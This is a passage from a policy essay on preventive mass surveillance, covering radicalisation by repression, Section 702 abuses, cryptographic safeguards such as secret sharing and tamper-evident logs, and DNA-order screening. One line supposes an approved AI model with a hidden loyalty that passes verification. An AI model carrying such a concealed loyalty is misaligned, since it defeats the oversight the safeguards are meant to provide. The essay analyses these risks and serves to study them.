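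Slower innovation matters more for preventive surveillance than for an ordinary police state, because the system must recognise weapons invented after it was built. As an invented example, suppose the number of known attack methods grows by 5% a year, while the state's ability to detect them grows by only 4%. A system that detects every method at first would detect 83% of them after 20 years and 62% after 50. A small gap in growth could therefore slowly produce a lapse, even if the system improved every year.

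A government could narrow the gap by buying foreign technology or by drawing engineers into surveillance, as China's police contracts seem to have done. But better facial recognition wouldn't help it detect a new way of making toxins. It would need biologists who felt free to investigate dangerous ideas and tell officials about them.

### Whether repression creates its own attackers

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that surveillance might increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, but later recruit her for a secret military base because they need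 her skills. By the time she receives a message from an alien civilization, she despises humanity so much that she invites the aliens to invade.

Ćirković claims that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual (the Ye Wenjie effect). This could create a vicious circle in which stronger surveillance leads towards totalitarianism, totalitarianism produces more would-be attackers, and the added threat seems to justify still stronger surveillance. Ćirković wants governments to limit totalitarian movements and invest in deradicalisation alongside or before any system like the High-tech Panopticon.

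The argument comes from a novel and includes no data. Even in the novel, ecological ideas, not a police state, radicalised Ye's main ally, an American billionaire. Real cases are mixed. Egypt imprisoned and tortured Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, in the early 1980s, and by many accounts he came out more extreme. But he had joined an underground cell as a teenager, long before his arrest. Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, developed in a democracy.

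Research on more ordinary political violence gives the idea some support, though the effect of brutality appears to vary from place to place. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, seemed to reduce attacks, and the results overall fitted backlash better than deterrence. In Chechnya, however, Lyall (2009) found that insurgent attacks fell by about 24% in villages shelled by Russian artillery, compared with similar villages that were not shelled.

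Comparisons between countries may help explain the difference. *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Abadie 2006) found that terrorism was most common at intermediate levels of political freedom, and less common in both free and highly authoritarian countries. A very repressive state may create many enemies and still stop most of them from acting. A democracy sliding towards entrenchment would have to pass through the middle range, although comparing different countries can't prove that it would become more violent on the way.

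The people in these studies mostly had political aims and wanted their own side to survive. The wish to kill everyone may have different causes, such as delusion or curiosity, and too few cases exist to study it statistically.

We can still calculate how strong the effect would need to be. If a system stops a share s of plotters, repression cancels the benefit once it multiplies the total number of plotters by 1/(1 − s).

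| Share of plotters stopped | Growth in plotters that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A hundredfold increase seems very unlikely, so the Ye Wenjie effect is a weak objection to a system that works extremely well. It is a much stronger objection to one that no longer works well but still frightens people. If such a system stopped only one plotter in five, a 25% rise in the number of plotters would leave the public no safer than with no system.

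Bostrom guesses that halving the number of attackers would barely change the risk. By the same reasoning, doubling it would add little, which also weakens Ćirković's argument. Ćirković notes that some attacks may need a minimum number of people working together, in which case the number of attackers would matter more. The attackers' skills would matter too. Ye is dangerous because the state that ruined her life then gave her a powerful transmitter, and a surveillance regime would also need experts, whether or not it had mistreated them.

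### Costs that rulers can survive

North Korea has survived far greater losses than Lichter and colleagues found. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per person there is about one-thirtieth of the South's. Surveillance caused only part of this gap, and central planning, sanctions and military spending also contributed, but the regime has accepted the combined loss for decades.

Other autocracies have accepted smaller economic losses. *Political and Economic Tradeoffs* (Kerr, 2023) explains that many at first left the internet fairly open because they wanted growth and investment. After the mass protests of the early 2010s, more of them came to see the internet as a threat to their survival and tightened control over it. They seem willing to give up growth when they feel unsafe.

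Slow losses are also hard to notice from inside a country. If fear cut yearly growth from 2% to 1.5%, the economy after 50 years would be 22% smaller than without the fear, but still more than twice its original size. People who compared their lives with their parents' would see progress. Most East Germans could watch West German television and compare their lives with those of West Germans, and in 1989 many left as soon as they could. North Korea punishes people for watching foreign films and for trying to leave, which makes it harder for them to make such comparisons or act on them.

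Carrozza and colleagues suggest that these harms could also affect the ruler through protest. Censorship and constant monitoring may erode public trust in the government, and research links lower trust to more protest. This is plausible, but the Stasi study found that surveillance also made people less active in politics, so distrust does not necessarily lead to protest.

Bad information is the most likely of the three harms to bring a regime down, because it can lead a ruler to misjudge a crisis that the regime could have survived with better advice. Even Ceaușescu fell only after communist governments had collapsed in neighbouring countries and his own army had changed sides. Poverty and distrust are more likely to weaken a regime than to bring it down, as long as the ruler can keep paying the security forces. The search for weapons could fail long before the regime does, because it depends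 on parents reporting their children and station chiefs admitting mistakes.

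## Whether legal limits on surveillance hold

Most evidence on surveillance states comes from dictatorships, where no court or newspaper could check the secret police. A democracy that built a preventive surveillance regime would start with courts and newspapers that could. Democracies already run large secret surveillance programmes, and the history of these programmes gives some idea of whether the law would keep such a regime accountable. The United States is the best case to study because leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries have made so much of that history public.

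### The Church Committee and the 1978 law

In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church began the first thorough investigation of the American intelligence agencies. It found that the NSA and its predecessors had been receiving, without warrants, copies of international telegrams from three telegraph companies since 1945. The CIA had opened private letters for about 20 years. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI had secretly tried to disrupt political groups through a programme called COINTELPRO, and it had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. Presidents of both parties had received political intelligence from the agencies, though none became impossible to remove from office.

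Official oversight had not uncovered the FBI's COINTELPRO programme by 1971, when burglars stole files from a small bureau office in Pennsylvania and posted them to newspapers. The FBI ended the programme within two months.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent. A special court reviews the government's applications in secret, without hearing from the target.

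### Bulk collection after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The agency intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries without warrants. It also collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which showed who had called whom and when, but not what was said.

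The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. Congress then legalised a similar programme, with a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008. The surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006, and more than a dozen of its judges later renewed that approval.

The government admitted to collecting the phone records only after Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog inside the government, then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and a month later Congress voted to end it. Under the replacement programme, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested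 particular ones. The NSA ended that programme in 2019, after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to.

Judges approved a surveillance programme in secret for seven years. They heard only from the government, and nobody showed them how little its records achieved. The programme ended about two years after the public got proof of it.

### Improper searches under Section 702

The 2008 law's main provision, Section 702, lets the agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The court approves general procedures once a year instead of individual targets. Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), up from about 89,000 in 2013. Many of these people write to Americans, so the Americans' messages end up in the databases too. FBI staff can search these databases for an American by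 name without a warrant if they have specific reasons to expect to find foreign intelligence.

FBI staff often searched for Americans without the required reasons. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the problem to about 2016, when Justice Department lawyers noticed a rise in improper searches. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Constitution. The FBI then required staff to justify each search for an American, but let them pick the justification from a drop-down list.

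In 2020 and 2021, FBI staff improperly searched Section 702 surveillance data for people arrested during protests, suspects in the Capitol riot, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. McBrien (2023), in *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse*, reports that one court opinion described 278,000 improper uses. The court issued that opinion in April 2022, and the public saw it 13 months later.

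| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Improper searches reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Included people arrested at protests |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Over 60,000 mislabelled searches, besides other violations |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Several thousand in 2022 and 2023 together |
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 127 between April 2024 and April 2025 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Unclear, because the FBI did not log every search |

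A single investigation of foreign hackers explains most of the jump in searches in 2021. Searches then fell sharply after the FBI changed its software. Until mid-2021, FBI systems searched the Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, and some staff didn't realise they were searching it. The FBI reversed that default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The court's complaints helped bring about these changes, but by then the violations had continued for about five years.

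Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024 and added stricter rules. A lawyer or supervisor had to approve nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department had to audit all of them. Over the next year, auditors found 127 improper searches out of 9,089, or 1.4%. Of the 127, 37 were typing errors and 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The department's inspector general considered this a substantial improvement but would not conclude from one year that the problem was over.

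Several officials worried that the stricter rules were leading staff to avoid searches they ought to run, and some had heard colleagues talk about "FISA jail". None of the staff who ran searches admitted to being reluctant themselves. If the officials are right, rules that make capture less likely can also make a lapse more likely, since an analyst who fears punishment for a bad search may avoid a necessary one and miss a plot.

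The audit also covered only the searches that the FBI had recorded. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that let staff pull up the messages of people in contact with a target without logging this as a search. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper records. But the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, cites press reports of a secret court ruling in March 2026 that found the FBI had been using another such tool, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. If the reports are right, the official counts for 2025 are too low, and nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

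### The 2026 expiry

The 2024 renewal was for only two years, so Congress would have to decide again. Such a deadline is a strong check because the law ends unless its supporters win a vote, even if nobody has discovered an abuse.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, a day after the House rejected an extension (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026). Members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Democratic support for an extension also collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran a housing agency, to lead the intelligence community temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

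The surveillance continued after the law expired. Under the law's transition rules, existing court approvals remain valid until their own expiry dates, and the court had given its yearly approval in March. The agencies can therefore keep collecting data until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service also reports that two senior senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap.

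By November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before a new Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed it. Congress had not decided by early December. Renewal in some form seems likely because officials have depended on Section 702 for 18 years. By the government's count, it supplies information for over 60% of the president's daily briefing, as McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

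### Weakening the watchdogs

The PCLOB was poorly placed to contribute to this debate because Trump dismissed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with fewer than the three members it needs to make formal decisions. Two of the dismissed members sued. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) argues that the president had no cause to fire them and that the outcome of their case could affect other agencies. The PCLOB did publish a report on Section 702 in 2026, but in the name of its staff.

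The FBI's own audit office has also weakened. It had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the FBI abolished the office's director position and moved the office into another division. The legal requirement to audit every search for an American expired in April 2026. The inspector general had recommended that the Justice Department continue the audits even without the requirement.

Another safeguard, in the 2024 law, bars political appointees from approving the most sensitive searches, such as those about politicians and journalists, and gives the decision to the FBI's deputy director. Dan Bongino, a podcast host who supported Trump and had never worked for the FBI, took that post in March 2025. The FBI classed his appointment as a career one, as it had with previous deputy directors, so the ban did not apply. The inspector general found no violation of the ban, so a president could put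 a loyal person in charge of these approvals without breaking the law.

All of this makes misuse harder to detect, but it doesn't prove that anyone has misused the system since 2025. GAO (2026) found the same weakness in the preliminary inquiries that the FBI calls assessments. The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations in these inquiries, and admits that this probably produces an undercount. Most of the known Section 702 violations came to light because of Justice Department lawyers, who work for an attorney general appointed by the president.

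### Programmes that governments dismantled

Britain shows that a legislature can remove a system completely. A 2006 law created a National Identity Register to hold fingerprints, personal details and a log of when organisations had checked someone's identity. The parties that formed a new government in 2010 had promised to abolish it. Parliament repealed the law that December, and by February 2011 contractors had destroyed the register's hard drives. Only about 15,000 people had received identity cards, so hardly anyone relied on the register. But in September 2025 a later government announced a national digital ID.

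An American case is closer to preventive surveillance. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency started Total Information Awareness, a project to find terrorists by searching for patterns in records of purchases, travel and other everyday activity. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after a public outcry. But some of the software moved to intelligence agencies under other names, funded from the classified budget.

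In both countries the public knew about the system before it was fully working, and no agency depended on it yet. These cases support setting limits before construction starts, but they give less reason for optimism about limiting a finished system that officials credit with preventing mass murder.

### How licence-plate readers spread

Surveillance tools can also gain new uses without a vote. Thousands of American police forces use Flock Safety cameras, which record passing number plates. Flock promoted them for finding stolen cars and missing people. Police in one town can search cameras all over the country, and in 2025 search logs showed that local officers had used the network to help with immigration enforcement. In Texas, an officer searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

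Neither use needed new equipment or a new law, since the officer only had to type a different reason into a box. Flock ended its trial projects with federal immigration agencies that August, and some towns have since dropped the cameras. This was possible only because the logs let the towns see what other police forces were doing with their data.

Section 702 has expanded more formally. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2025 the court approved a new certification for counternarcotics. Drug trafficking, though a serious crime, is very different from the terrorism that Congress mostly had in mind when it passed the law in 2008.

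### Why secret threats are harder to review

Most people whose messages an intelligence agency reads never find out, so they can't challenge it in court. When police search a house for stolen goods, the owner knows about it, and if the case goes to trial, a defence lawyer can challenge the search in public before a judge who hears both sides. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. In another case, a federal judge ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches of Section 702 data had been unreasonable, but the ruling didn't become public until January 2025, and police had arrested the defendant in 2011.

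Secrecy also limits what legislators can do. In June 2026 Senator Ron Wyden wrote an open letter to warn colleagues about the court's March ruling before they voted. In it he could say only that the ruling described "serious abuses", and he asked them to read a classified letter in a secure office (Wyden, 2026). The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked the administration to publish the ruling by 15 May, but it had refused. The public learned of the ruling from the press (The American Prospect, 2026).

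A system meant to prevent mass destruction would need even more secrecy. If a dangerous pathogen required one unusual ingredient, the government could not reveal that its software looked for purchases of that ingredient, because this would tell attackers what to buy. It might have good reason to keep what the software looks for secret even from most judges and legislators. Outsiders could not then check whether the software was looking for buyers of the ingredient or for members of a political party.

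Judges would also find it hard to refuse a search request. Suppose an attack would kill ten million people and officials claim that a search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it. The search would save 1,000 lives on average, and most judges would think that justified a lot of intrusion. If the real chance is 1 in 100 million, the search would save only a tenth of a life on average. Judges have no experience of such attacks to help them decide which figure is closer. They could also share the blame for a catastrophe if they wrongly refuse, but will probably never hear about the search again if they wrongly approve it.

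Governments could reduce this problem by appointing security-cleared lawyers to argue against them. The surveillance court now has to hear from independent advisers in each yearly review of Section 702. These advisers can test the government's legal arguments, but they depend on the agencies to disclose what the software does. The court learned of the FBI's filter only after Justice Department lawyers came across it.

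### Delayed correction or legalisation

The more optimistic of two common readings of this history is that oversight works, but slowly. Investigators eventually exposed each abuse, and the government then ended the programme or tightened its rules.

| Abuse | Began | Public learned of it | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of telegrams | 1945 | 1975, from Congress | 30 years | The NSA stopped, and Congress passed the 1978 law |
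| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971, from stolen files | 15 years | The FBI ended it |
| Warrantless wiretapping | 2001 | 2005, from the press | 4 years | Congress legalised a similar programme |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013, from a leak | 12 years | Congress ended it |
| Improper FBI searches | About 2016 | 2019, from a court opinion | 3 years | New rules from 2021, and a law in 2024 |

The 12 years for phone records is the time until the public had proof, since USA Today had already described the programme in 2006.

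The pessimistic view is that oversight mostly legalises what the agencies have already built. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the surveillance court cannot protect Americans because it keeps reapproving Section 702 despite well-documented violations. The history of wiretapping fits the pessimistic view well, as does the 2024 law, which partly wrote existing FBI policies into statute.

Legal checks have affected how officials may search Americans' data, and FBI searches have fallen since 2021 by more than unrecorded searches could easily explain. The checks have had much less effect on how much the agencies collect, as the number of foreign targets has nearly quadrupled since 2013. Congress ended the phone-records programme, which had achieved almost nothing, but kept Section 702, which officials find useful. A preventive surveillance regime that seemed to work would probably be treated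 like Section 702, with tighter rules on access and steadily wider collection.

### Capture and recovery rates in democracies

The five delays in the table add up to 64 years and average almost 13. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, that comes to an average of nearly one hidden abuse under way at any time, counting only those that eventually came out. Abuse of surveillance has therefore been normal in the United States, but capture, meaning rulers whom elections and courts could no longer remove, has not happened.

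The absence of capture is weak evidence that legal limits hold. With a capture rate of 1% a year, a country would have a 44% chance of avoiding capture for 81 years. The American record alone rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3.6% a year. Adding 20 other democracies with 75 capture-free years each would lower that upper bound to about 0.2%, but only if they were not chosen because they stayed democratic. Even then, the lower bound would be weak evidence about Bostrom's system, because none of these countries had cameras on every citizen.

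The five abuses took an average of 13 years to correct, which is a rate of about 8% a year. It would be a mistake to use this as the recovery rate, because the people who exposed them had free newspapers, independent courts and elections. Four of the five also came out under a later president than the one in office when they began, and a new president can disown a programme more easily. Under entrenched rulers there might be no successor for decades, and the surveillance system could identify a leaker like Snowden before the documents reached a journalist.

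## Designs meant to restrain the operators

Laws mostly punish misuse of surveillance data after officials have read it. Some computer scientists would build limits on access into the equipment, so that nobody could read the data until several independent bodies agreed. This is the idea behind structured transparency, the safeguard Bostrom mentions.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" to describe systems that enforce rules, set in advance, about who can learn what, when, and how they can use it. A secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the result without learning how a neighbour voted. In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel, who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of a sniffer dog. An officer who searches a bag for a bomb sees everything in it, but an officer with a good dog learns only whether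 there is a bomb. The owner can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer can't easily lie about it.

Most data access works less well than the dog. Anyone who receives a copy of the data can reuse it, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. Useful facts also tend to come with irrelevant ones (the bundling problem), as when people show a whole driving licence to prove their age. An overseer could watch for misuse, but that adds another person who sees everything (the recursive oversight problem).

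### One search from start to finish

Imagine that making a certain pathogen takes a chemical, a machine and a DNA fragment, each from a different supplier. Many laboratories buy one or two of these, but hardly anyone buys all three. A search for people who did could work like this:

1. The suppliers encrypt their sales records so that no single agency can read them.
2. AI software looks for the pattern in the encrypted records and flags one match, without a name.
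3. Five bodies learn what the pattern was and how many people matched it. They are the police, a court, a privacy regulator, a committee of the legislature and a scientific academy. Three of them must approve before anyone learns more.
4. The system records the request and the approvals in a log.
5. It then decrypts the customer's name and the three purchases. Everything else stays encrypted.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five guarantees, and this search needs all of them.

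| Guarantee | Meaning in this search |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The software can compare purchases that nobody can read |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out other customers' purchases from the result |
| Input verification | Digital signatures show that the records really came from the suppliers |
| Output verification | Auditors can check that the approved software ran correctly |
| Flow governance | Nobody can read the name or change the rules without three approvals |

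Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) built a working system for matching encrypted records, described in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*. They started from a real case in which the FBI collected the phone records of about 150,000 people who had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. One phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers, but the FBI had also obtained the records of some 149,999 innocent people.

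One method encrypts each record with a separate layer for every agency taking part. These layers are random, so two records of the same person look different. The agencies then take turns, each replacing its own layer with a temporary one that always turns the same name into the same string of characters. At the end the agencies can see which strings match, but not whose they are. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can make the results unreadable to everyone by deleting the key to its temporary layer.

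This works because the agencies can add the temporary layers in any order. For example, let the number 3 stand for a name. One agency cubes it, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, which is 4. Another raises 4 to the fifth power, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 12. If the second agency goes first, it gets 13, which the first agency then turns into 12. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work backwards to the name.

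Segal and colleagues processed 150,000 records in 10.5 minutes on three servers. At that speed, about 390 groups of three servers could check one record a day for everyone in the world. Any large government could afford that many servers.

Video would be far more expensive. Homomorphic encryption, one method of computing on encrypted data, takes heavy computation even for simple tasks. If it made the analysis 1,000 times as expensive, the lowest estimate for AI monitoring would rise from $63 per person a year to $63,000. Designers of a freedom tag would probably analyse the video on the tag and upload only the alarms. The guarantees would then depend on a device that any attacker could take apart at home.

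### Splitting a key

The method that Segal and colleagues tested requires every agency to take part. A rule that requires only three of five agencies needs secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that any three holders can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random curve whose height is 7 when x is zero, such as 7 + 2x + x². It gives each of the five bodies one point on the curve. The heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of those points, so any three bodies can work out the curve and find the key. Two bodies can't, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their two points. Real systems again use remainders and very large numbers.

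Three holders could also make an archive permanently unreadable by destroying their pieces of the key. This could matter a great deal after a coup or invasion. The German occupiers of the Netherlands used Dutch population records to find Jews, and in March 1943 resistance members set off explosives in the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only about 15% of the records. If the records had been encrypted with a split key, three officials could have made all of them useless in minutes. A new ruler could start another archive the next day, but would not inherit decades of recordings.

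### Logs that expose tampering

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later code, and anyone who has saved a recent code can detect the change. The entries can stay secret, because a cryptographic commitment locks in an entry's contents without revealing them to anyone else.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a design for a public log of this kind for American courts. A judge posts a commitment to each surveillance order. When the police ask a company for data, they post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request matches a judge's order without revealing the contents of either. The paper mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor who spied on a love interest for about a year by forging judges' signatures.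 With such a log, the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had issued an order.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, by Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, aims to make unauthorised surveillance harder. The police could use the decryption key only with a warrant, and only after creating a trail that the public can audit, as Boston University's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* explains. A rule like this could have stopped FBI staff from using a filter to read Americans' messages without logging a search.

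A log contains only what people enter in it. Frankle and colleagues admit that technology alone can't make a log match real events. If a company and a police force both want to hide a disclosure, the company can hand over the data and neither has to log it.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". He wants mathematical proofs where they are possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

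Nielsen is hopeful because Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German, yet large technology companies seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. Most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely gave work to people with different motives. He concludes that some obvious improvements haven't been tried.

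Apple's restraint, however, may have little to do with design, since Apple can't arrest anyone, its customers can leave, and courts can punish it. These limits are much weaker for a government that runs the only surveillance system in the country. Nielsen himself says surveillance is naturally a monopoly, so it is hard to see where competition would come from. His essay sets a useful goal for designers, but it doesn't describe a system that would meet it.

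The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that everyone should be able to use surveillance cameras, which he expected to spread whatever the law said. He imagined two cities full of cameras, one where only the police see the pictures and one where any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters.

Citizens with cameras have sometimes held the police to account. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. But the video led to a conviction because prosecutors and a court acted on it. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied to Brin in 2008 that equal access to information does not give people equal power. For example, a citizen who learns a police officer's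 name still can't arrest the officer.

Brin's second city would also help attackers, who could watch the freedom officers and learn what sets off an alarm, and stalkers, who could follow anyone. A safer version would put cameras only on the officers and release the recordings a year later, with details of weapons removed. But whoever removed those details would be tempted to remove embarrassing mistakes as well.

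### Key-holders who give in

Designs of this kind work best against one dishonest employee. Garfinkel mentions that NSA staff looked up their partners and former partners often enough to have a nickname for it, "LoveInt". An analyst acting alone would find this much harder if each search needed three outside approvals and left a permanent record.

Designs that require several key-holders to approve a request give less protection when the government controls the key-holders. If three of five must approve, and each independently has a 10% chance of giving in to an illegal request during a year, the chance that at least three give in is 0.9%. If there is also a 2% chance that a new government replaces all five with loyalists, the chance of an illegal approval rises to 2.8%. Requiring five of nine holders instead would lower it only to 2.1%, because the same government could replace nine people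 almost as easily.

In the 1990s, the United States planned to split keys in this way for the Clipper chip, a government-backed device for encrypting phone calls (Monteiro 2026, *Security Is Not Enough*). Two agencies would each hold part of every chip's key. Both agencies, a standards institute and a division of the Treasury, answered to the president.

A later proposal, "judge, jury and encryptioner", adds randomly chosen people whose personal devices the police must find before they can unlock a phone. A ruler would have to involve many strangers in each abuse, and one of them might talk. Its designers concede that it fails if the police can secretly coerce all the official custodians or routinely silence the people chosen.

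Many of the best safeguards also depend on searches being slow and rare. In one design that Monteiro discusses, the police must physically hold a phone for a set period before they can open it, which rules out mass surveillance. But preventive surveillance needs constant searches of everyone. Even after a second AI model dismissed 99% of the false alarms, 80,000 a day would remain. If three bodies each spent ten minutes on every alarm, they would need 5,000 people on shift, and only about one alarm in 3,700 would be real. Many reviewers would probably soon approve requests without reading them.

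### Deciding what counts as a threat

A proof can show that the government is running the approved software, but not that the software looks for the right things. If the approved model has a hidden loyalty, the proof will still correctly confirm that this model is running. Trask and colleagues say of the whole approach that one must always ask for whom a flow of information is ideal.

In 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse on customers' phones. The design used secret sharing so that Apple could not open flagged images until an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add political images to the list of images to detect. Monteiro argues that the objections went beyond security, so a more secure design would not have answered them. Apple dropped the plan in 2022 and later said that scanning for one kind of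 content could lead to demands to scan for others.

Publishing the search rules would help outsiders spot political ones. Segal and colleagues adopt the principle that any process using private information about people who are not under suspicion must be public. But rules for finding weapon-makers would often have to stay secret. Garfinkel describes research that would partly solve this by letting the government prove that a secret rule has certain properties, such as not using a person's religion. This works only for properties that someone can define precisely. For example, a rule that searches for people who buy cloth, paint and wooden poles wouldn't use any political information, but it would find a lot of protesters.

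### Emergencies and the police

If a pathogen could spread within hours, no government would accept a system that waited a day for three approvals, so designers would have to include an emergency override. They could prevent its secret use by making it expire after a day and alert all five bodies at once. But a government can keep renewing an emergency in public. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the authorities had used it to put climate activists under house arrest. It lasted almost two years, and parliament then made some of its powers permanent.

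A government can also order the removal of a safeguard. Apple introduced stronger encryption for customers' cloud data, and British officials responded with a secret order for access to it. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in 2025 and challenged the order. According to Monteiro, officials reportedly agreed to drop it after American leaders intervened, and then issued another order limited to British citizens' data.

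Even a perfect design controls only the data in its own system. Once the police have a name, no software controls what they do to that person. They can also arrest someone the system never flagged, buy location data from a private company or install separate cameras. The design could still help a court by showing that the police had no alarm to justify an arrest, but only if the court is willing to ask for that evidence.

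### When encryption fails

All these guarantees also depend on mathematics that somebody may later break. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

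The statement does not identify the weak methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advises assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption, is affected. Segal and colleagues' method relies on a mathematical problem closely related to the one behind elliptic curves, so it might need replacing too.

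New encryption can't protect copies already stolen. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If an encryption method has a 2% chance of failing each year, its chance of failing within 25 years is about 40%. Secret sharing would still protect a divided key, since two pieces reveal nothing even if mathematics advances. But a thief who could break the encryption would not need the key. A surveillance agency that discovered a weakness before anyone else could likewise read the archive without asking the key-holders or leaving an entry in the log.

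Newer methods can fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats being able to replace an algorithm quickly as more important than trusting any particular one. In a surveillance system, this ability creates another risk, because whoever can replace the algorithm can install a weak one. The holders would also have to approve updates, and they would need experts who could recognise a bad one.

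### Monitoring materials instead of people

A government could avoid many of these problems by collecting much less information. The title of a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *Surveil things, not people*, sums up this approach (listed in EA Forum's *Surveillance*). Bostrom suggests something similar as partial protection against biological weapons. Besides screening laboratory staff, he would license amateur biology and have a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA-making machine.

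Narrow monitoring greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a million people order DNA, including half of the world's 8,000 plotters, and the software is as accurate as in the earlier example (it catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else). On the first day, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 customers instead of 8 million people, and four in five alarms would be real. But the system would not monitor the other 4,000 plotters at all.

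A list of DNA orders would also be little help to a dictator, who couldn't use it to find strike leaders or blackmail many judges. If someone captured the system, citizens could still organise against them, so the recovery rate would hardly change. None of the safeguards for a full preventive surveillance regime preserves that ability to organise.

DNA screening works fairly well where companies do it properly. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in the journal Science that they had used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins in more than 70,000 ways. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After the developers updated it, the software caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which versions were likely to work and did not make the proteins.

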